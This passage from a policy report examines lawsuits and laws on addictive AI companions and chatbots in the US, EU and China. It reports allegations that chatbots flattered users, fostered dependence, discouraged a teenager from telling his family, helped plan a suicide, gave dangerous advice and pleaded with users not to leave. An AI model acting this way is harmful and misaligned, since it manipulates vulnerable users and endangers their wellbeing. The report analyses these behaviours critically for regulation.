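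Conway did not decide whether the app had contributed to the boy's death, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the complaint's factual claims are true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide the question either. By then Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving companion platforms.

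In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, apply the same reasoning to a general-purpose assistant. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his closest confidant, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his suicide. They also allege that GPT-4o's memory, human manner and constant agreement were design choices that fostered his dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use.

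He died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. The case therefore concerns how the model behaved before that update, and OpenAI can't resolve it by pointing out that it withdrew the update within days.

### The states' lawsuits

State governments are instead using their consumer protection laws, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Under these laws, a state can often win without tracing one person's injury to one feature. Florida filed a chatbot lawsuit in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

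Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, while pretending to be compassionate. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. No court has ruled on these claims.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. It also wants rules that cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

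Those figures make it unlikely that the typical teenager is overusing ChatGPT. They are weak evidence about the teenagers the states are worried about, because an average of 15 minutes can include a few who spend hours, and a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework in the afternoon may confide in it at night. OpenAI could fill this gap by publishing how use is spread across teenagers and how much of it happens after midnight.

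The demand for industry-wide rules is more persuasive, because Meta's settlement in August bound only Meta, and a teenager who finds ChatGPT too restrictive can download a companion app instead.

### American statutes and bills

California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Customer service bots are exempt, but a general-purpose assistant could fall within the definition.

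Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Mills singles out this right because users don't have to wait for a regulator to act.

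An early draft would also have required companies to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that clause. Removing it may have made little difference, since a companion's sympathy is fairly predictable.

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025 and gives adults more protection than California's does. Operators must tell users of any age that the companion is not human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

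A three-hour timer will rarely go off, since even the heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues averaged under 28 minutes a day. It might go off for someone absorbed in a long late-night role-play.

Connecticut has also acted, with SB 5, which Mills groups with the California and New York laws as narrowing what companion companies can do.

The Addictive Design Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, takes the more ambitious approach of naming specific features, including typing bubbles (the moving dots that suggest someone is writing), avatars and stored personal information. These are easy to recognise, which would help both courts and companies' engineers. But they are also common in products that aren't addictive, such as a bank's help chat. Memory alone had little effect in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, and there is no comparable trial of typing bubbles. An AI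 companion without an avatar or typing bubbles could still send messages pleading with the user to stay.

Bills that regulate chatbots by their potential effects can be too broad. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have prohibited making companion chatbots available to children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of causing certain harms. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors using these products.

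### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from engagement. The orders are part of a study and are not accusations of lawbreaking, but the FTC can use what it learns in later cases.

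The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to reveal which metrics they use to choose between versions of a chatbot. This power may be the most useful American measure on overuse. The FTC has also received a 67-page complaint about companion apps, according to Mills.

### What European law already covers

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An AI companion that talks a user out of taking their medicine could meet that standard, but one that keeps a user awake for an extra twenty minutes probably doesn't. Roeingh notes in *Europe Wants to Regulate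 AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026) that the Act was not designed with human-AI relationships in mind.

Providers now also have to make clear that people are dealing with a machine. News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?* questions the effect of this rule. The rule doesn't apply where this is obvious, as it is to most people who open Replika. It should be more useful to people an agent contacts, such as the landlord who haggles with Muse.

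Privacy law has produced the clearest penalty so far. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, for using people's data without a proper legal basis and for inadequate age checks. The decision did not address whether Replika is addictive, and a company could correct both faults without changing how its companion behaves.

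### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices that, according to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), "pre-dated the data and attention economy". The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. If they adopt the act, its rules will apply 12 months after it enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

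The proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, even if the user buys nothing. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification of existing law. Covering continued use matters for AI companions because a companion that pleads with a user to keep talking at bedtime takes up the user's time rather than money.

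Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, explains that adults would be able to turn off any feature that a company designed to encourage such use, or could reasonably have foreseen would do so. Examples include autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some AI interactions. The AI interactions are those that simulate a personal relationship to keep people engaged, according to a report on the leaked draft by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (2026), *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀*.

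An off switch for autoplay has a clear effect, but the effect of a switch for simulated relationships would depend on the product. It might make ChatGPT plainer in manner, with little loss of helpfulness if the British trial is a guide. Because the simulated relationship is Replika's product, turning it off would leave a user little reason to keep the app.

Article 10 bans interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but only for online platforms, while Article 10 would reach any company that deals with consumers through an online interface. It comes with a blacklist of ten practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and two of them could matter for companions:

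- Companies may not repeatedly ask users to reverse a decision they have made. One plea after a goodbye might escape this rule, while five in a row probably would not.
- They may not fake a notification that someone has contacted the user. Whether this covers "Leo misses you" depends on whether a character counts as someone.

Users would also be able to cancel subscriptions online in a few clicks. That should make leaving easier, though a character could still make users feel guilty about it.

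The proposal also contains rules on AI agents that act for consumers, but Sibony and colleagues leave open whether those rules would protect people well. This question will matter more as agents do more of the shopping. A misleading offer that fools an agent such as Muse costs the user as much as one that fools the user directly, but consumer law has mostly dealt with what would mislead a person.

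The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread violations. With revenue of about $50 billion a year, OpenAI would face a maximum fine of roughly $3 billion.

Critics attack the proposal from both sides. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank that favours innovation, calls addictive design a "made-up category". It argues that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe reading a good book. The point about evidence is largely right, because most research on feeds and chatbots measures habits or attachment rather than a disorder. But people can overuse something without being ill, and an off switch serves the same wish to cut back as the limits that people set for themselves in *Digital Addiction*.

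ITIF's second point is harder to answer because heavier use can also be a sign of a better product. Regulators may penalise good products unless they can see what the company was trying to achieve or what users say about the extra time.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, thinks the proposal is too weak. She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group, and wants addictive features to be off until people turn them on. The Commission considered and rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among people who supported EU action in its consultation, 58% preferred to opt in. She expects companies to hide the switches in confusing menus, as they did with cookie choices, and then blame the law for the annoyance.

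She is probably right about the default, because the student who is still typing at two in the morning is the person least likely to look for a setting. But with a default of "off", the housebound man would have to find out for himself why his companion had turned formal. Asking people directly when they first install the app might suit both of them better.

Commentators also disagree about who counts as vulnerable. The draft would let authorities judge a practice from the standpoint of people impaired by a "misfortune or circumstance", as well as the young, the disabled and the credulous. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the draft requires a circumstance grave enough to impair judgement, even though tiredness, distress or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure.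 The draft might therefore cover recent bereavement but not ordinary loneliness, which is much more common among companion users.

Some opponents doubt that the EU needs the law. Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing rules already address these harms (Goutbeek, 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). Germany's government has questioned whether the 2005 directive needs to become a regulation, Cailian Press reports. In February 2026 the Commission used the Digital Services Act to reach a preliminary finding against a short-video platform's endless scrolling and autoplay, which supports the companies' argument about feeds. But a private chat with a companion is much less like the platforms the Digital Services Act was written for.

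The Commission estimates that the whole package would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, and cost businesses €678 million a year. Those totals also cover loot boxes, influencers and subscription traps, so they don't show whether the rule on simulated relationships is worth its cost.

### The KIDS Act

The Digital Fairness Act's off switch is for adults. Children's use of chatbots falls mainly under the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026. Neither act is law yet. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding articles.

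Much of the attention has gone to social media, where the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on their own on certain platforms. Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. As Roeingh describes it, companies would have to:

- avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
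- stop reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it
- assess the risks before launch and, unless they are small businesses, keep monitoring afterwards
- make chatbots inside social networks and games easy to opt out of, without switching them on automatically or displaying them prominently.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The text of the EU Kids Act is less sweeping, because it permits emotional engagement that doesn't create dependence. Roeingh doubts that companies can predict which engagement will do so. A companion may remember that a child was lonely, say it missed her and invite her back tomorrow without any single message being objectionable, and the same design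 may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. He also points out that the article doesn't mention model training, which produces much of the agreeable behaviour.

The limit on memory is much clearer, but its benefits are uncertain, and the British trial tested memory only on adults. Memory can also protect users. If a girl mentions suicide on Monday, the chatbot should still have a record of it on Tuesday, and the safety exception is meant to allow this. A company relying on the exception would have to keep the conversation to decide whether it might matter later.

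For children under 13, access would depend on parental controls. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, asks why these children could use an AI companion with a parent's permission but could not hold an account on some social networks. She draws on a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly. Parents put the figure at 26%, and they can hardly supervise use they don't know about. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with AI.

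The survey also gives some reason to treat companions separately. Among teenagers who used them, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. But the figure for AI inside social media was 57%, so the survey doesn't suggest that companions are uniquely hard to stop using. Galissaire notes that these figures reflect how teenagers feel and are not a diagnosis.

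### China's rules

China adopted its Interim Measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The first draft, released in late December 2025, targeted addiction and other psychological harm (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*).

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reviews each article of the final Measures, which cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Services without such interaction, such as customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, are excluded. Most Britons who turned to AI for company used general-purpose products. If the same is true in China, the exclusions leave a gap. It is unclear whether the Measures would cover a work assistant that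 someone confides in every night, since it was built for work but is used for emotional interaction.

Providers may not flatter users excessively, induce emotional dependence or damage their real relationships. They also may not design a service to replace social interaction. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a reminder that the content comes from an AI, and another reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. If a user seems to be at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

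Article 19 more specifically requires services to give users an easy way to leave, by button, voice or keyword. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. This rules out nearly all the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, including the cliffhanger.

The rules for minors are the strictest. Companies may not offer them virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services, and every minor must use a special mode with time limits. Parents can see summaries of their child's use and block particular characters.

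Users can also copy and delete their chat histories, and a company that closes a service must give advance notice where it can. Namvarpour and colleagues have asked for similar data rights. These measures don't help users whose companion stays available but changes personality after an update.

The fines are small, usually about $1,500 to $15,000, with a maximum of about $30,000 if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Regulators also have the stronger options of stopping a company from registering new users or ordering it to close the service. App stores must check that a service has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

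### Comparing the approaches

A rule on addictive AI has to define what it forbids clearly enough for companies to follow it. It should also cover adults, who can be as attached as teenagers, and be backed by some evidence that its remedy works.

| Rule | Can the feature be defined? | Are adults covered? | Does evidence support the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (in force) | Yes, for notices and breaks | Partly; break reminders are only for known minors | Weak for reminders |
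| New York's companion law (in force) | Yes | Yes | Weak for reminders |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (in force) | Only broadly | Yes | Hard to judge, since it applies only to significant harm |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Yes for autoplay, poorly for simulated relationships | Yes | Some, from limits that people set for themselves |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | Yes for memory, poorly for dependence | No | Little for the limit on memory |
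| China's Measures (in force) | Yes for exits, poorly for dependence | Yes, on emotional services | Good for exits, weak for reminders |

The easiest rules to define mostly require reminders, which have the weakest evidence behind them. Rules against "dependence" address the real problem, but a company can't tell from its code whether it has broken one. It would need to follow users for months and compare them with people using a different version of the agent.

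China's exit rule does best on all three tests. An inspector can check compliance in an afternoon by saying goodbye to a few hundred AI characters. The rule also covers adults, and the farewell experiments support it, though they suggest the benefit is modest.

Laws could avoid the problem of definition by requiring evidence instead of banning features. They might require a large company to test whether a new version of its product makes people use it more than they want to, and to give the results to a regulator. The KIDS Act's risk assessments and China's safety reports, which include data on how long people use a service, are steps in this direction. Neither requires an experiment that could distinguish a product people value from one they can't stop using.

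### Free speech and privacy

In the United States, any rule about what a chatbot may say must comply with the First Amendment. Requiring a notice that the chatbot is not a person is the safest option, because courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts. A ban on chatbots saying "I missed you" would be much easier to challenge. Adults have a right to read romances in which lovers plead with each other, and a user who writes a clingy character for his own story could argue that he is doing much the same thing. Legislators can't rely much on Conway's refusal to treat a chatbot's output as speech, because it came early in a case that then settled.

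China's rules raise a different concern, political surveillance. The article that forbids inducing emotional dependence also forbids content that undermines national unity or violates "socialist core values". A company that has to monitor intimate conversations for signs of addiction can use the same tools to monitor them for political content.

Protecting users also tends to require knowing more about them. A company can't treat minors differently until it knows which users are minors, and finding out may mean asking everyone for identity documents or a face scan, or guessing their ages from their conversations. The Digital Fairness Act avoids some of this because its limits on targeted advertising and personalised prices for minors apply only when a company is reasonably certain of a consumer's age. The company need not collect extra data to find out. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points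 out that this also makes the protection narrower than it first appears.

Detecting dependence is even more intrusive, because a person or a program has to read the conversations. Parental summaries carry a similar risk. A parent might learn from a summary that a teenager was trying out new pronouns with a chatbot, and the teenager could lose the one place where that felt safe. An exit rule avoids this problem, because a company can let everyone leave without knowing how old or how lonely they are.
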